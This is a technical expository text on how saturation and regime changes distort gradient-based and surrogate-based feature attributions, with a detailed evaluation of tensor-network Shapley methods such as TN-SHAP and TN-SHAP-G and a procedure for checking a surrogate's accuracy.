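Sigmoid and tanh units flatten at both ends. A sigmoid with output $p$ has slope $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at an input of 0 and about 0.0025 at an input of 6. A softmax output has the same slope with respect to its own logit, the score that enters the softmax. The usual training loss for classifiers, $-\log p$ for the correct class, flattens as the model becomes confident in that class. At $p=0.999$, its slope with respect to the correct class's logit is only −0.001. For this reason, Shi, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *GAUGE*, computed their gradients from the logit of the predicted class instead of from the loss.

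Attention saturates inside language models. An attention layer combines information from several tokens, using weights that a softmax computes from one score per token. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) notes that a small weight $\alpha$ becomes large only once its score rises by about $\log(1/\alpha)$. For example, a weight of 0.001 reaches about ½ when its score rises by 6.9. Extrapolating from the slope at the starting point gives an increase in the weight of only 0.007, about 70 times too small.

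Attention can also be flat when the weights are large. Let $s_k$ be the weight on token $k$, $a_k$ its score and $g_k$ the slope of the output $z$ in that weight. The slope in a score is then

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial a_j}=s_j\sum_k s_k\,(g_j-g_k).$$

If the tokens that share most of the weight carry the same information, their $g_k$ are nearly equal and the slope almost vanishes, however large each $g_k$ is. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) proves this and calls the effect attention self-repair. Suppose two such tokens share nearly all the weight. As in the masked game of the capped sum, masking one leaves the output unchanged, because its weight moves to the other, but masking both changes the output.

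An inactive ReLU unit has zero output and zero slope. In *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways*, Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2021) prove that such a unit has a Shapley value of zero when the units of its layer are the features and zero activation is the baseline. But removing other units can change which units are inactive. The researchers demonstrated this with 1,000 photographs on VGG-16, an image classifier, by repeatedly removing the active units with the smallest estimated effect until 10 per cent of all units remained. About 69 per cent of the remaining units were initially inactive and switched on during the pruning. They designed the procedure to find such cases, so 69 per cent is not typical. Still, a unit that is off at the query point can be on for other coalitions, where it may affect the output.

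### Saturation along integration paths

Concern about saturation motivated two attribution methods in 2017, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT. DeepLIFT, by Shrikumar and colleagues, compares each unit's activation with its activation at the baseline. Its Rescale rule replaces a unit's slope with the change in its output divided by the change in its input. For the capped sum this ratio is ¼, so $a$ gets ¼ and $b$ gets ¾, the same as with integrated gradients. Sarpong and Commey note that the two methods converge when the increments are small. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (2018) extends integrated gradients to hidden units, so a unit whose effect has reached a cap still gets credit for the change before the cap.

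Integrating from a distant baseline doesn't remove the influence of the flat region, however. Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, divided the path where the output first passes 90 per cent of its total change. They computed attributions from each part separately for 2,500 ImageNet photographs, using the logit of the labelled class, a baseline of zero and 200 steps.

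| Network | Part of the path needed for 90% of the change | Size of the attributions from the saturated part, relative to the earlier part | Cosine similarity of the earlier part to the full attributions | Cosine similarity of the saturated part to the full attributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 28% | 2.5 | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| ResNet-50 | 38% | 1.8 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| VGG-19 | 49% | 1.7 | 0.80 | 0.87 |

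The saturated part of the path produced only a tenth of the change in output but dominated the attributions. This could not happen with the capped sum, which is flat in every direction beyond the cap. An image network's output can be flat along the path but have large slopes with respect to individual pixels, if the pixels' effects cancel.

Miglani and colleagues suggest comparing the usual attributions with those from the earlier part of the path alone. In tests that removed pixels in order of their attribution, the earlier part gave a better ranking than the whole path for all three networks, and its attributions were also less sensitive to small changes in the image. Much of what the saturated part adds on photographs therefore looks like noise.

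The saturated part need not be noise in other models. Adding $3a-b$ to the capped sum leaves the output unchanged along the path, because $b$ equals $3a$ there. The Shapley values become 3.5 and −2.5, and integrated gradients gives 3.25 and −2.25. The earlier part of the path alone gives 0.9 and 0, which hides two large effects that cancel. A user who cares about these effects should keep the saturated part.

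*Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) takes a similar approach and concentrates on the part of the path where the output changes fastest. *IG2* (2024) instead replaces the straight line with a path that leaves the saturated area sooner. Changing the path also changes how credit is divided. For the capped sum, all the credit goes to whichever of $a$ and $b$ the path moves first.

### Saturation in gradient-based patching of language models

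Researchers who study the internal parts of language models face the same problem. Activation patching replaces one internal activation with its value on another prompt and measures how the output changes. This takes one run of the model per component, and *Beyond Patching* (2026) reports about 10,000 connections in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once by multiplying each activation's change by its gradient, but the estimate is too small wherever the loss is locally flat. According to *Beyond Patching*, averaging the gradient along a line between the two prompts' embeddings reduces the error.

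Several recent corrections use less computation, and the capped sum is a useful test for them. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes adding second-order terms, which can help where the function is curved. But every derivative of the capped sum is zero at the query point, so a correction calculated there adds nothing. *Whose Effect Is It?* finds that gradients at the midpoint between the two states come close to the effect of patching. On examples that mirror one another, the error of the starting-point gradient is about twice as large as the midpoint error and has the opposite sign. This rule assumes a smooth function, and the midpoint gradient of the capped sum is also zero because the path reaches the cap before halfway.

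*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) uses a few real patches to learn the typical error, then corrects for it on other components or prompts. This avoids relying on derivatives, but it still estimates the effect of patching each component by itself. In the capped sum, those effects are zero, and the output changes only when both features are patched. The paper warns that accurate estimates for single components do not imply that a group of them is faithful when patched together.

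Saturated attention does not always matter in practice. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, freezing the attention weights preserved 90 per cent of the effect of patching a whole state, so little of that effect came from attention moving between tokens. When the interventions were along directions learned by optimisation, however, part of their effect came largely from changes in the attention weights. Ordinary differences between two prompts may therefore leave attention on the same tokens, while an unusual baseline could switch it to different ones.

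### How regime changes mislead a surrogate

A regime change separates two kinds of behaviour that may each be simple. Two common forms are a threshold on a mixture of features and a gate, which multiplies one signal by a number near 0 or 1 that depends on other features. The output $g\,a+(1-g)\,c$ is close to $c$ when the gate $g$ is near 0 and close to $a$ when $g$ is near 1. With $g=\sigma(20(b-½))$, the gate goes from 0.12 to 0.88 as $b$ moves from 0.4 to 0.6. A switch of attention between two tokens has the same form, with $g$ as the weight on one of them.

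If $b$ is 0 at the baseline and 1 at the query point, the gate is almost fully closed or open in every coalition. However steep the gate is, the masked game then has no interactions among more than two features, apart from a tiny error. Steepness matters only for surrogates and probes that use intermediate values of $b$.

With baseline $(0,0)$ and query point $(1,1)$, the function $\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1.5)$ is zero until $a+b$ passes 1.5, then rises with slope 1 in each feature. Suppose we fit surrogates by least squares to inputs spread evenly over the unit square. The function is zero on seven eighths of that square.

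| | Output at the query point | Slope in $a$ at the query point | Shapley value of each feature | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.50 | 1 | 0.25 | |
| Linear surrogate | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.31 |
| Multilinear surrogate, with a product term | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.55 |

Neither surrogate describes the flat side, where the slope is 0, or the active side, where it is 1. The product term improves the fit but not the Shapley values. A multilinear surrogate fitted to the four coalitions is $½z_az_b$, which gives each feature its correct Shapley value of ¼. The choice of fitting points causes the error here, since a multilinear function can represent this masked game exactly.

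The residuals of the linear surrogate form a V when plotted against $a+b$, falling from 0.07 at the baseline to −0.07 at the threshold and then rising to 0.39 at the query point. A jump in the output, such as one from a steep gate, produces two separate clusters instead. The surrogate's coefficients also depend on the sampling region. For example, samples within 0.35 of the query point give slopes of exactly 1.

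### Stable regions and abrupt transitions in language models

Trained language models have boundaries of this kind. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues found them in the residual stream, the vector that each layer of a transformer reads and updates (*Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, 2024). They took the vectors for two prompts after the first layer, moved from one to the other in 50 steps, and measured the change at the last layer. When the prompts differed in meaning, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in", the output stayed almost constant, jumped, and then stayed almost constant again. When the prompts had similar meanings, the output changed almost linearly.

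They repeated the test on 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, using OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The jump became sharper in larger models and with more training, and was absent in models with random weights. They saw similar results in several other families, but not in Gemma.

These stable regions are much larger than the linear regions of a ReLU network. An interpolation typically crossed only one boundary between stable regions, but hundreds or thousands of gates in the last layer alone changed sign along the way. The linear-region check could therefore fail thousands of times on a path where the behaviour changes only once, so the number of linear regions is a poor estimate of the number of regimes.

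If the baseline and the query point lie in different stable regions, the gradient is small at both, and nearly all the change in output happens in a narrow part of the path between them. Integrated gradients needs enough steps to sample that part. For the capped sum, evaluating the gradient at the right-hand end of each of three steps gives a total attribution of 0 instead of 1, because all three points lie beyond the cap. Ten steps give 0.8.

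Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, measured how far activations can move before the output responds. They rotated activations at the second layer of six models, including Gemma-2-9B, and recorded the angle at which the response at the second-to-last layer crossed a threshold. Some directions represented concepts such as gender or wealth, and others were random. For one measure of the output, the least and most responsive directions differed by a factor of up to about 70. A radius that is safe in one direction can therefore be far too large in another, and a test with random noise can miss the directions in which it is too large.

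They also combined pairs of directions. The boundary fitted the curve $x^p+y^p=1$, where $x$ and $y$ are the sizes of the two components, each divided by the size at which that direction alone crosses the threshold. Random directions gave $p$ close to 2, which is a circle. Concept directions gave about 2.3, so an equal mixture of two has to go about 5 per cent further to cross the threshold than it would on the circle. The difference is small but consistent across models.

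Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, compared activations from real text with random synthetic ones that had the same mean and covariance. In Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, they measured how fast the output changed along circles through pairs of activations. Between two real activations there was a barrier where the output changed quickly, which synthetic pairs generally lacked. The height of the barrier distinguished real from synthetic pairs with an AUROC of 0.94 to 0.996, where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance. A model can therefore look smoother on synthetic activations than it is between two real inputs.

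Some of these boundaries mark changes in behaviour that users would notice. Finlayson and colleagues found separate regions in Llama 3 8B Instruct for refusing a request and complying with it. Moving the activation at a single token position into the refusal region made the model refuse a harmless request.

Boundaries can also come from how a feature is written in text. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) finds that a model's internal representations separate more than expected where numbers gain a digit, as between 9 and 10. The paper proposes that this happens because the number of tokens or characters changes there, and attention patterns change with it. The separation grows in later layers. The jump behaves like a constant added at the boundary, regardless of the distance between the two numbers. Changing a child's age from 9 to 10 in a prompt might therefore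 have a larger effect than changing it from 8 to 9, though the paper measured representations and did not establish how much the output changes.

The pattern also appears outside text. *Features Emerge as Discrete States* (2025) finds that the most influential features learned from a model of three-dimensional shapes behave almost like on-off switches. As these features were gradually removed, their transitions clustered around the halfway point. Diagonal probing with a single node at $t=½$ would therefore evaluate such a model where it is changing fastest.

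### Symptoms and how to follow them up

One check compares the effects of adding each feature to the baseline with the effects of removing each feature from the query point, which requires $2n+2$ model outputs. On an additive model, both sets of effects sum to the total change. For the capped sum, the additions sum to 2 and the removals to 0, when the true change is 1. For $\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1.5)$, the additions sum to 0 and the removals to 1, when the true change is 0.5. Additions that sum to more than the true change suggest a cap or duplicated information, and removals that do so suggest a threshold. Removals also sum to too much for a product such as $ab$, so the next step is to evaluate the model at intermediate values.

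| Symptom | Likely cause | What to check | What may help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero gradient, but masking several features together has a large effect | saturation at the query point | the output at about 20 points between baseline and query point | Shapley values from coalitions, or log-odds if only the final output saturates |
| Integrated gradients do not sum to the output change | too few steps through a steep part | whether the sum approaches the total with more steps | more steps where the output changes fastest |
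| Probed attributions do not sum to the output change | a bend inside the box | an extra node, and second differences | a method that uses only coalitions |
| Residuals form a V or two clusters | a surrogate fitted across a boundary | residuals against the network's output and against sums of features | splitting the region |
| Attributions jump as the radius grows | the region has reached a boundary | closely spaced radii and several random seeds | a smaller region, if the question is local |

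These symptoms can have other causes. Omitting an interaction with a yes-or-no feature also produces two clusters of residuals, and adding the missing term removes the clusters. Attributions can also jump between radii because each run draws different samples, which is why the seeds need to vary.

Miglani and colleagues recommend plotting both the output and the gradients along the integration path. If the plot shows one clear jump in the output between two neighbouring points, ten steps of bisection locate it to within a thousandth of the distance between them. Each step requires computing one more output.

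### When the remedies fail

Heidari and colleagues say that a smaller neighbourhood, a richer feature map or a higher rank solves the problem, but they never compared results before and after a remedy on an input with known saturation or a regime change. They did not vary the neighbourhood, and they tested feature maps on only one dataset, with irregular results. Their rank experiments used artificial functions that were already multilinear. With one such function of four features, raising the surrogate's rank from 2 to 4 increased its average $R^2$ from 0.79 to 0.998. This shows that extra rank fixes a lack of capacity, but it is not evidence about saturation, which those functions did not have.

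**A smaller region** works when the question is local. With a baseline of $(0.8,0.8)$ instead of $(0,0)$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1.5)$ is affine across the whole box, and each feature correctly gets 0.2. For the capped sum, however, moving the baseline above the cap removes the bend but also makes the total change zero, which leaves nothing to attribute. Shrinking the sampling ball around the query point is worse, because the original question remains but the surrogate gives every feature zero.

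**A richer feature map** works when the function bends in each feature at a point that doesn't depend on the other features. For example, $\min(a,1)+\min(b,1)$ is a plain sum of the mapped features $\min(a,1)$ and $\min(b,1)$. These maps can only approximate $\min(a+b,1)$, where the position of the bend in $a$ depends on $b$. Fitting a sharp boundary also requires points on both sides of it.

**A higher rank** doesn't help when the surrogate already has enough capacity. The multilinear surrogate for $\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1.5)$ already contains every multilinear term in two features, so a higher rank can't raise its $R^2$ above 0.55 on the unit square. For the ten-feature cap, rank 2 is enough, and a higher rank can't make up for a sample that lacks the empty coalition.

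Explaining the **log-odds** instead of the probability removes saturation only if the saturation comes from the final sigmoid or softmax. Miglani and colleagues found extensive saturation in logits, before any softmax. Switching to logits can even increase the influence of the saturated part of the path, because it removes the softmax, which shrinks the gradients there when the probability is close to 1. In single precision, a probability rounds to exactly 1 when its log-odds exceed about 17, so one has to take the score from inside the model instead of converting the probability back. In a model with more than two classes, a feature that raises all the logits equally changes no probability but still gets an attribution in each logit. Explaining the difference between two logits avoids this.

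**Splitting the region** gives each regime its own surrogate. For $\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1.5)$, the surrogates are 0 below the threshold and $a+b-1.5$ above it, and both are exact. The attribution needs both surrogates because three coalitions lie below the threshold and one lies above. Evaluating each coalition with the surrogate for its side of the threshold gives outputs of 0, 0, 0 and 0.5, and therefore the correct Shapley value of ¼ for each feature. Averaging the two surrogates' attributions with equal weights would instead give ½, because the first surrogate gives each feature 0 and the second gives each feature 1. No fixed weighting is right for every threshold.

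Diagonal probing does not work on the combined surrogate, because the surrogate's output along the diagonal is no longer a single polynomial. Evaluating all 1,024 coalitions on the surrogates is a practical alternative with ten features, but not with forty. Splitting also requires a reliable rule for deciding which side a coalition is on, and a wrong assignment near a jump can cause an error as large as the jump. The number of pieces can also grow quickly, since ten thresholds that vary independently can create 1,024 regimes. Splitting is most promising when the output has a few large stable regions, even if the network crosses thousands of linear regions between them.

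## Fitting a multilinear surrogate and checking it

Shapley values can be computed exactly and efficiently from a multilinear surrogate, so the only error is the difference between the surrogate and the neural network. *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* gives exact algorithms for models that are themselves tensor networks, and notes that the same task is NP-hard for neural networks, so no efficient general method is known. The attributions are therefore exact for the surrogate, but how well they describe the neural network depends on the surrogate's capacity and the outputs used to fit it.

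### How a tensor network stores the coefficients

A tensor network replaces the $2^n$ coefficients of a multilinear function with small arrays whose products reproduce them. For example, these are the coefficients of $1.5+2a+3b+4ab$:

| | without $b$ | with $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| without $a$ | 1.5 | 3 |
| with $a$ | 2 | 4 |

The second column is twice the first, so the table has rank 1 and the function is a single product, $(1.5+2a)(1+2b)$. Subtracting the constant 1.5 makes the columns no longer proportional, so the rank rises to 2 and the function becomes a sum of two products, $(1.5+2a)(1+2b)-1.5$. The interaction $4ab$ is the same in both cases, so rank does not measure the strength or number of interactions.

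The simplest tensor network for many features is a tensor train, which gives each feature a small matrix and multiplies the matrices together:

$$f(x)=A_1(x_1)\,A_2(x_2)\cdots A_n(x_n),\qquad A_i(x_i)=B_i+x_iC_i.$$

The first matrix is a single row and the last a single column, so the product is one number. Each feature appears in only one matrix and is never squared, so the function is multilinear. The width $\chi$ of the matrices is called the rank or bond dimension. With $\chi=16$, a train for fifty features stores 24,640 numbers instead of about $10^{15}$ coefficients. For ten features, it stores 4,160 numbers, about four times as many as the 1,024 coefficients it replaces.

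Each link between neighbouring matrices carries only $\chi$ numbers, which have to represent every joint effect between the features on its two sides. Heidari and Rabusseau prove that too small a rank sets a minimum error. Suppose we write the coalition outputs as a matrix, with a row for each subset of the features on one side of the link and a column for each subset on the other. The total squared error is then at least the sum of the matrix's squared singular values beyond the $\chi$th. (Singular values measure how much each successive rank contributes.) More training data cannot lower this minimum, but a different arrangement of the links can. For features joined in a ring, a tensor train generally needs a rank of about $\chi^2$ to match a ring-shaped tensor network of rank $\chi$.

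### TN-SHAP step by step

Heidari and colleagues call their method TN-SHAP. They tested it on three regression tasks from the UCI repository of public datasets: Diabetes (442 rows, 10 features), Concrete (1,030 rows, 8 features) and Energy (768 rows, 8 features). The procedure was as follows:

1. Standardise the features and the target, and train a ReLU network with hidden layers of 256, 256 and 128 units.
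2. Choose a test input as the centre and find its 100 nearest neighbours.
3. Collect 50 to 100 network outputs from slightly perturbed inputs in this group, and $2n^2$ outputs from diagonal probes. This makes about 250 model calls per centre.
4. Fit a surrogate of rank 16 to these outputs, with a learned feature map for each feature. The surrogate is a balanced binary tree, which joins features in pairs, then joins the pairs, and so on up to a single output.
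5. Compute Shapley values and interactions for all 100 inputs by probing the surrogate, with no further calls to the neural network.
6. Compare the results with exact values from all $2^n$ coalitions.

Rank 16 restricts these surrogates very little. A link that separates $k$ features from the rest needs rank at most $2^k$. In a balanced tree over eight features, the top link separates four from four, so rank 16 is enough to represent every multilinear function of the mapped features. With ten features split five and five, representing every such function would require rank 32.

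### Results on Diabetes

The table shows averages over all 89 test inputs. KernelSHAP-IQ, the comparison method, extends Kernel SHAP's regression approach to interactions. The times in brackets include each input's share of the time spent fitting the surrogate. Because the target is standardised, the errors are in squared standard deviations of disease progression.

| Order | Method | Time per input (ms) | Cosine similarity | Mean squared error ($\times10^{-4}$) |
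|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | TN-SHAP | 2.8 (68.2) | 0.994 | 4.8 |
| 1 | KernelSHAP-IQ, 100 calls | 87.5 | 0.990 | 7.9 |
| 1 | KernelSHAP-IQ, 1,000 calls | 635 | 0.980 | 15.4 |
| 2 | TN-SHAP | 3.9 (69.3) | 0.64 | 3.9 |
| 2 | KernelSHAP-IQ, 100 calls | 87.5 | 0.50 | 5.7 |
| 2 | KernelSHAP-IQ, 1,000 calls | 633 | 0.63 | 3.4 |
| 3 | TN-SHAP | 5.1 (70.5) | 0.14 | 1.9 |
| 3 | KernelSHAP-IQ, 100 calls | 178 | 0.09 | 1.9 |
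| 3 | KernelSHAP-IQ, 1,000 calls | 738 | 0.18 | 2.8 |

These results support using TN-SHAP for single-feature values on this dataset, where the typical error was 0.022 standard deviations of the target. However, a cosine of 0.994 means that the errors, taken together, are at least 11 per cent as large as the attributions. The largest attributions are probably right, but a small one could have the wrong sign.

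The results don't support using TN-SHAP for interactions, because its errors appear to be about as large as the interactions themselves. Its typical errors were 0.020 for a pair and 0.014 for a triple. The interactions are typically 0.024 and 0.012, judging by the errors of the sampler that apparently returned only zeros.

The poor scores for interactions may come from the choice of fitting points, so the network could still be close to multilinear. For example, single-feature probes, which make one feature present or absent and set the others to $t$, can't distinguish $ab+cd$ from $ac+bd$. With a baseline of zeros and a query point of ones, both functions equal $t+t^2$ when the feature is present and $t^2$ when it is absent. Both also have a Shapley value of ½ for each feature, but they have no pairwise interactions in common.

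With ten features, the probes determine only the total of each feature's pairwise interactions, which gives 10 equations for 45 unknowns. They also give 10 equations for the 120 three-way interactions, so the 50 to 100 perturbed inputs have to determine the remaining 145 unknowns and all the higher-order interactions. The probes are much better suited to Shapley values, because their end nodes lie very close to the smallest and largest coalitions, which matter most.

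### A mismatch in the baseline, and what the speed-up includes

Ten features have only 1,024 coalitions, so a budget of 2,000 model calls covers all of them, and KernelSHAP-IQ's regression should then return the exact interactions, with a cosine of 1. In the paper's appendix, however, its cosine for pairs is only 0.72 at a budget of 2,000 and 0.68 at 10,000, and its cosine for single-feature values gets no higher than 0.992. Heidari and colleagues do not explain these shortfalls.

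Sampling error is an unlikely cause. A Monte Carlo estimator from the same software library has exactly the same cosines and errors as KernelSHAP-IQ at both budgets, and the runtime stops growing at about 0.46 seconds. Both methods have probably evaluated every coalition and computed correct values for a slightly different masked game, perhaps one that represents absent features differently. If so, the accuracy comparison in the table above is between values for different games. TN-SHAP's scores against full enumeration are unaffected, as long as its surrogate and the enumeration use the same baseline.

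The speed advantage also depends on how many inputs share a surrogate. Heidari and colleagues claim in their abstract that TN-SHAP is 25 to 1,000 times faster at comparable accuracy. For single-feature values on Diabetes, it was 31 times faster than KernelSHAP-IQ with 100 calls when fitting time is excluded, but only 1.3 times faster when it is included. If the 65 milliseconds of fitting time per input is one fit averaged over 100 inputs, that fit took about 6.5 seconds. The baseline software needed less than half a second per input for budgets that cover every coalition. For a single ten-feature input, enumerating the coalitions can therefore give exact values sooner, and the surrogate starts to save time at about 15 inputs.

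The surrogate's speed advantage is clearer on inputs with more features. On artificial multilinear functions of 50 features, TN-SHAP took 20 milliseconds per input and KernelSHAP-IQ took 447. The results for that test include only runtimes, and fits with 40 or 50 features needed careful initialisation.

### How much rank the surrogate needs

Heidari and colleagues also fitted surrogates of increasing rank to an artificial tensor tree with known interactions. The last three rows of the table give the $R^2$ between the surrogate's attributions and the exact ones.

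| $R^2$ of | Rank 2 | Rank 3 | Rank 4 | Rank 5 | Rank 6 | Rank 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs in training | 0.704 | 0.797 | 0.860 | 0.978 | 0.991 | 0.999 |
| Shapley values (order 1) | 0.895 | 0.963 | 0.964 | 0.998 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Pairs (order 2) | 0.853 | 0.903 | 0.962 | 0.998 | 0.997 | 1.000 |
| Triples (order 3) | 0.731 | 0.736 | 0.911 | 0.990 | 0.995 | 1.000 |

The paper concludes that rank five or six is enough for all three orders. It gives the target's rank as 16 in the text and 14 in the caption, but neither number is a good measure of the target's complexity. According to the appendix, these artificial functions have four features, and so only 16 coefficients. A balanced tree splits four features into two pairs, and a link between two pairs never needs a rank above 4. If the run in the table also used four features, rank 4 was already enough to represent any multilinear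 function of them, so the gains beyond rank 4 came from easier training. The result therefore doesn't show what rank is needed for ten or fifty features.

In the training curves, single-feature values settled by about epoch 200, while interactions kept improving. Stopping training when the single-feature values look stable may therefore be too early for pairwise interactions.

### Why a good fit is not enough

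$R^2$ averages the squared error over coalitions, whereas the guarantees for attributions depend on the worst coalition. The running example $2a+3b+4ab$ needs rank 2. This is the best that a surrogate of rank 1 can do:

| Coalition | True output | Rank-1 surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0.58 |
| a | 2 | 1.82 |
| b | 3 | 2.88 |
| a and b | 9 | 9.04 |

The surrogate's $R^2$ is 0.991. Its Shapley values are 3.70 and 4.76 instead of 4 and 5, errors of 8 and 5 per cent. Its interaction is 4.92 instead of 4, an error of 23 per cent. The same small output errors partly cancel in the Shapley values but add up in the interaction.

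Heidari and colleagues report an apparently far worse failure in an appendix experiment, where they fitted rank-2 surrogates to an artificial multilinear function of four features, with 30 random seeds. The $R^2$ of the outputs averaged 0.96, but the $R^2$ of the Shapley values averaged −0.45, which is worse than predicting their mean every time. $R^2$ was 0.92 for pairs and 0.82 for triples. A few very bad runs must have pulled the Shapley average down, since $R^2$ can't exceed 1 and its standard deviation across seeds was 2.4.

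Their explanation is that most of the function's variation comes from interactions, so the Shapley values themselves hardly vary. Dividing even a small error by a tiny variance makes $R^2$ strongly negative. This can happen in general, but it does not fit the experiment as they describe it. Each feature's Shapley value includes half of every pairwise interaction and a third of every triple, so strong interactions make it vary too. The inputs were independent and normally distributed, which makes different products of features uncorrelated. With no products of more than three features, the variance of the Shapley values, averaged over the four features, is at least a twelfth of the output's variance. Their mean squared error is at most a quarter of the output's. Apart from sampling variation, this gives

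$$R^2_{\text{Shapley}}\;\ge\;1-3\,\bigl(1-R^2_{\text{outputs}}\bigr),$$

or about 0.88 for an output $R^2$ of 0.96. The surrogates of rank 6 and above are also puzzling. Their output $R^2$ rounds to 1.0000, but the Shapley values scored only 0.94 to 0.95. An error in the attribution code or in the comparison seems more likely than a lack of variance. Running the whole procedure on a function with known Shapley values, before using it on a real network, would reveal such an error.

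### A surrogate that takes coalitions as inputs

TN-SHAP-G (Heidari and Rabusseau, ICML 2026) fits its surrogate to the masked game's multilinear extension, which takes each feature's presence or absence as input instead of its value. Multilinearity then holds by construction, and the method instead assumes that a low-rank tensor network can reproduce the game.

The method explains predictions about graphs. For a molecule, each atom is a feature, and the tensor network has one array per atom and one link per chemical bond. Each array has one slice for "absent" and one for "present". Mixing each atom's slices in the proportions $1-t$ and $t$ gives the output at an intermediate point of the multilinear extension. Replacing one atom's mixture with "present" minus "absent" gives the derivative that is integrated to get that atom's Shapley value.

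On small molecules from the Mutagenicity dataset, the surrogate's scores had an average cosine similarity with exact enumeration of 0.993 for single atoms and 0.969 for pairs. The similarity for pairs was much higher than on Diabetes, but the two experiments differ in data, model and fitting points as well as in the type of surrogate. Reaching a cosine above 0.95 for single atoms took about 50 model calls, compared with 500 for permutation sampling and 5,000 for SHAP-IQ, a sampling method for interactions.

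The choice of fitting points made a large difference to the estimates of triple interactions. Heidari and Rabusseau took 20 molecules with at least one triangle of mutually bonded atoms and measured the interactions within these triangles. Sampling designed for single atoms and pairs gave a cosine of 0.48. Adding coalitions that differ only in the atoms of a triangle raised it to 0.91, but also increased the number of training coalitions from 156 to 282. Uniform sampling with 282 coalitions reached 0.75, so part of the gain came from having more data. The added coalitions also help because a triple interaction is a signed sum over eight coalitions that differ only in those three features, and they supply some of these eight.

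Their theorem on the number of model calls covers only average error, measured against the best surrogate of the same shape and rank. The number of calls needed grows almost in proportion to the number of atoms when the rank and the bonds per atom are limited. According to the theorem as stated, halving the typical error beyond that of the best surrogate takes four times as many calls, but the detailed proof supports only a slower rate, which would take sixteen times as many.

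### How well $R^2$ predicts accuracy

Heidari and Rabusseau recommend the $R^2$ on held-out coalitions as a practical proxy for attribution accuracy. They plot the two against each other for the same surrogates at different stages of training and find a strong correlation, but some of it arises only because both scores improve with training. The correlation is therefore weaker evidence that $R^2$ can be used to distinguish good surrogates from bad ones across different inputs or baselines.

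Other results in the same paper show the limits of the proxy. The first three rows below use 30 molecules each and differ in the feature values that represent an absent atom. The last row uses six molecules and a graph transformer, whose attention can connect distant atoms directly.

| Test | Held-out $R^2$ | Cosine, order 1 | Cosine, order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline of means | 0.953 | 0.997 | 0.868 |
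| Baseline of zeros | 0.919 | 0.976 | 0.878 |
| Baseline of ones | 0.991 | 0.998 | 0.719 |
| Graph transformer | 0.524 | 0.915 | not reported |

The baseline of ones had the highest $R^2$ and the least accurate pairs. Its coalition outputs varied about 30 times as much as those with a baseline of means, so it could have a high $R^2$ despite much larger absolute errors. The graph transformer had a poor $R^2$, but its single-atom values mostly pointed in the right direction. $R^2$ is therefore useful for tracking one surrogate during training, but no fixed threshold guarantees accurate attributions.

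A sum check can pass even when the surrogate fits the neural network poorly. Shapley values must add up to $v(N)-v(\varnothing)$, a property called efficiency in *TT-FSI* (2026), which uses tensor trains to compute a related interaction index. Any multilinear surrogate's attributions therefore add up to the surrogate's own total change, apart from rounding. On protein graphs with up to 620 nodes, Heidari and Rabusseau report gaps of only $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-5}$, even though they describe the surrogates' $R^2$ only as above 0.8. Gaps this small confirm that the integration works, but they are almost no evidence about the fit. Comparing the sum with the neural network's outputs is more useful, but it tests the fit on only two coalitions, $N$ and $\varnothing$.

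### What the change of inputs loses

A surrogate over coalitions describes one input and one baseline, so it can't be reused across a cohort. In one timing test on 20 molecules, fitting the surrogate took about 4 seconds, while GraphSHAP-IQ, an exact method that exploits the local structure of graph networks, took 2.1 seconds per query. In another test, a single query took 198 seconds in total with the surrogate method TN-SHAP-G and 12 with GraphSHAP-IQ. TN-SHAP-G became faster on most molecules only after between 20 and 50 repeated queries on the same molecule, and a user who saves the exact values from the first query doesn't need to repeat it. There is a better case for using the surrogate on large graphs with dense neighbourhoods, where GraphSHAP-IQ ran out of memory.

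The surrogate also gives no information about feature values between the baseline and the query point. It can divide a 40,000 price difference between a house and a typical one among the features, but it can't predict the effect of adding ten square metres. Tabular data usually has no graph to indicate which features to link, so the user has to choose an arrangement and check whether another one changes the result.

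### An acceptance procedure

The numbers in this example are invented. A network with ten features values a house at 40,000 above a typical one. The owner needs each feature's attribution to within 2,000, and the interaction between floor area and location to within 1,000. These tolerances should be set before fitting. The surrogate takes feature values as inputs and is fitted to 300 of the network's outputs, 200 at probes and 100 at inputs perturbed with noise of 0.1 standard deviations. It attributes 22,000 to floor area and gives the interaction as 5,000.

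**Held-out coalitions.** We compare the surrogate with the network on 122 coalitions not used to fit it. They include the empty and full coalitions, the ten with one feature and the ten with all but one, because errors there affect Shapley values most. The other 100 are random. On those, the network's outputs have a standard deviation of 9,000 and the surrogate's typical error is 800, so $R^2$ is 0.992.

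**Worst-case error.** The largest error is 2,100 on the random coalitions and 700 on the other 22. If no coalition had an error above 2,100, the simple bound on the error in each Shapley value would be 4,200. Using the lower figure for the 22 coalitions reduces this bound to 3,360, which still exceeds the tolerance. The true maximum could be higher than 2,100. Finding no larger error in 100 random coalitions gives 95 per cent confidence only that at most about 3 per cent of coalitions have one.

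The bound is pessimistic, so a surrogate that fails it may still give accurate enough attributions. We can instead estimate the attribution errors directly, because they are the Shapley values of the residual game, whose value on each coalition is the network's output minus the surrogate's. Using ten random feature orders and their reverses requires 182 network outputs. If the largest estimated error for any feature is 600, with a standard error of 200, it is comfortably within 2,000.

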